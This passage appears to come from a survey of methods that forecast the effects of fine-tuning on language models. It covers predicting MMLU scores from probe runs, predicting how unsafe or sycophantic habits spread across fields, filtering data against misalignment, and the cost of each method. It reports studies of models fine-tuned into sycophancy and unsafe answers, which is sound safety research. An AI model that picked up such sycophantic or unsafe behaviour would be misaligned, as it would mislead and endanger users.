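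This predictor was trained on past LoRA runs of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and tested on 370 others. Its root-mean-square error for MMLU accuracy was 1.47 points.

| Inputs | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|
| Extrapolating the probe's loss | 7.43 |
| Dataset statistics only | 3.50 |
| Probe signals only | 3.38 |
| Speed of the loss's fall in the probe | 3.33 |
| Scores of small models trained on the same data | 2.11 |
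| Dataset statistics and probe signals | 1.47 |

The ten probe signals together predicted no better than how fast the loss fell. They helped only when combined with the dataset statistics.

The runs varied widely, which makes prediction easier. The reported errors imply that final scores had a standard deviation of about 17 points, and one run scored 20.2 per cent, worse than guessing on four-option questions. Many of the datasets were also deliberately cut down or corrupted variants of the same sources, so the held-out runs probably resembled the training runs. Choosing between two good datasets is harder. If the errors are independent, the predicted difference between two runs is typically off by about 2.1 points, nearly as much as LESS gained over random selection on average. For Llama-3-8B, where the predictor had 400 runs to learn from, the prediction error rose to 5.02.

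Forecasts of a final score can look better than they are if the starting points differ. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) found this problem in forecasts for individual problems in reinforcement learning. Signals available before training captured 54 and 58 per cent of the predictable variation in final accuracy on two models, but only 30 and 24 per cent of the variation in the gain. TuneAhead's main result avoids this weakness because every run starts from the same model and is scored on the same test.

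A different regularity helps to predict how far a bad habit will spread. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on unsafe or sycophantic answers in one field, such as medicine, and measured the same trait in others. They found that

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{new}}) \approx c + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}}),$$

where $p$ is the share of answers that show the trait and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve (50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes 1). With $c=-1$ and $\beta=0.5$, a rate of 50 per cent in the trained field goes with 16 per cent elsewhere, and 98 per cent goes with 50. When they fitted the line on four models and predicted the fifth, the median $R^2$ was 0.67 for unsafe answers and 0.94 for sycophancy. The prediction needs the rate in the trained field, so the fine-tuning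 has to happen first.

### Cost, access and output

| Forecast | What it needs | What it scores | What it gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | Weights, reference answers | Single examples | A ranking, and the change in loss for a small step |
| Average hidden state | Activations, test questions | A whole dataset | A rate of behaviour, sometimes far off |
| Projection onto a trait | Activations, a trait direction | Single examples | A ranking |
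| Similarity to safety data | Activations, the safety data | Safety examples, for a given task | A choice of safety data |
| Language model reading the data | The text, answers from the target model, past runs on other models | A whole dataset | A probability for each failure |
| TuneAhead | Weights, a short probe, hundreds of past runs | A dataset with its training settings | A final score |

A forecast for a whole dataset doesn't identify the examples to remove. To find them, Chen and colleagues gave their forecast to a classifier that deletes suspicious examples. On 1,000 UltraChat conversations, the filtered data led to less misalignment on the multiple-choice questions than the unfiltered data did. But the results were mixed when compared with deleting the same number of examples at random, and open-ended conversations showed no clear benefit.

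Several methods cannot be used on closed models because outsiders lack the necessary access. Chen and colleagues could not run Wang and colleagues' method on models such as GPT-4.1 because it needs activations. Their nearest substitute was to ask the model the test questions before fine-tuning, and this alone scored 0.41, worse than guessing. Comparing new data with the safety data requires the safety data, which developers rarely publish.

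Kowal and colleagues timed their methods on the same 1,000 examples. Projecting the training answers took 57 seconds. The projection difference took 142 seconds because the model must also generate its own answers. Influence functions took 1,161 seconds, not counting the time to estimate the Hessian. They did not time the plain gradient dot product.

Wang and colleagues' forecast took 10 to 27 per cent as long as fine-tuning. But fine-tuning Qwen3-14B on the panda data took only 42 minutes on one GPU, so someone with a few candidate datasets could train on each and measure the effect directly.

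TuneAhead's probe takes about eight minutes, compared with roughly three GPU-hours for a full run. With a pass mark of 55 per cent on MMLU, screening saved 58 per cent of the computation and kept 94.5 per cent of the successful runs. However, the 1,300 runs used to build the predictor would take about 3,900 GPU-hours even with one seed each. If screening always saved 58 per cent, a firm would have to screen more than 2,000 candidate runs to save that much computation.
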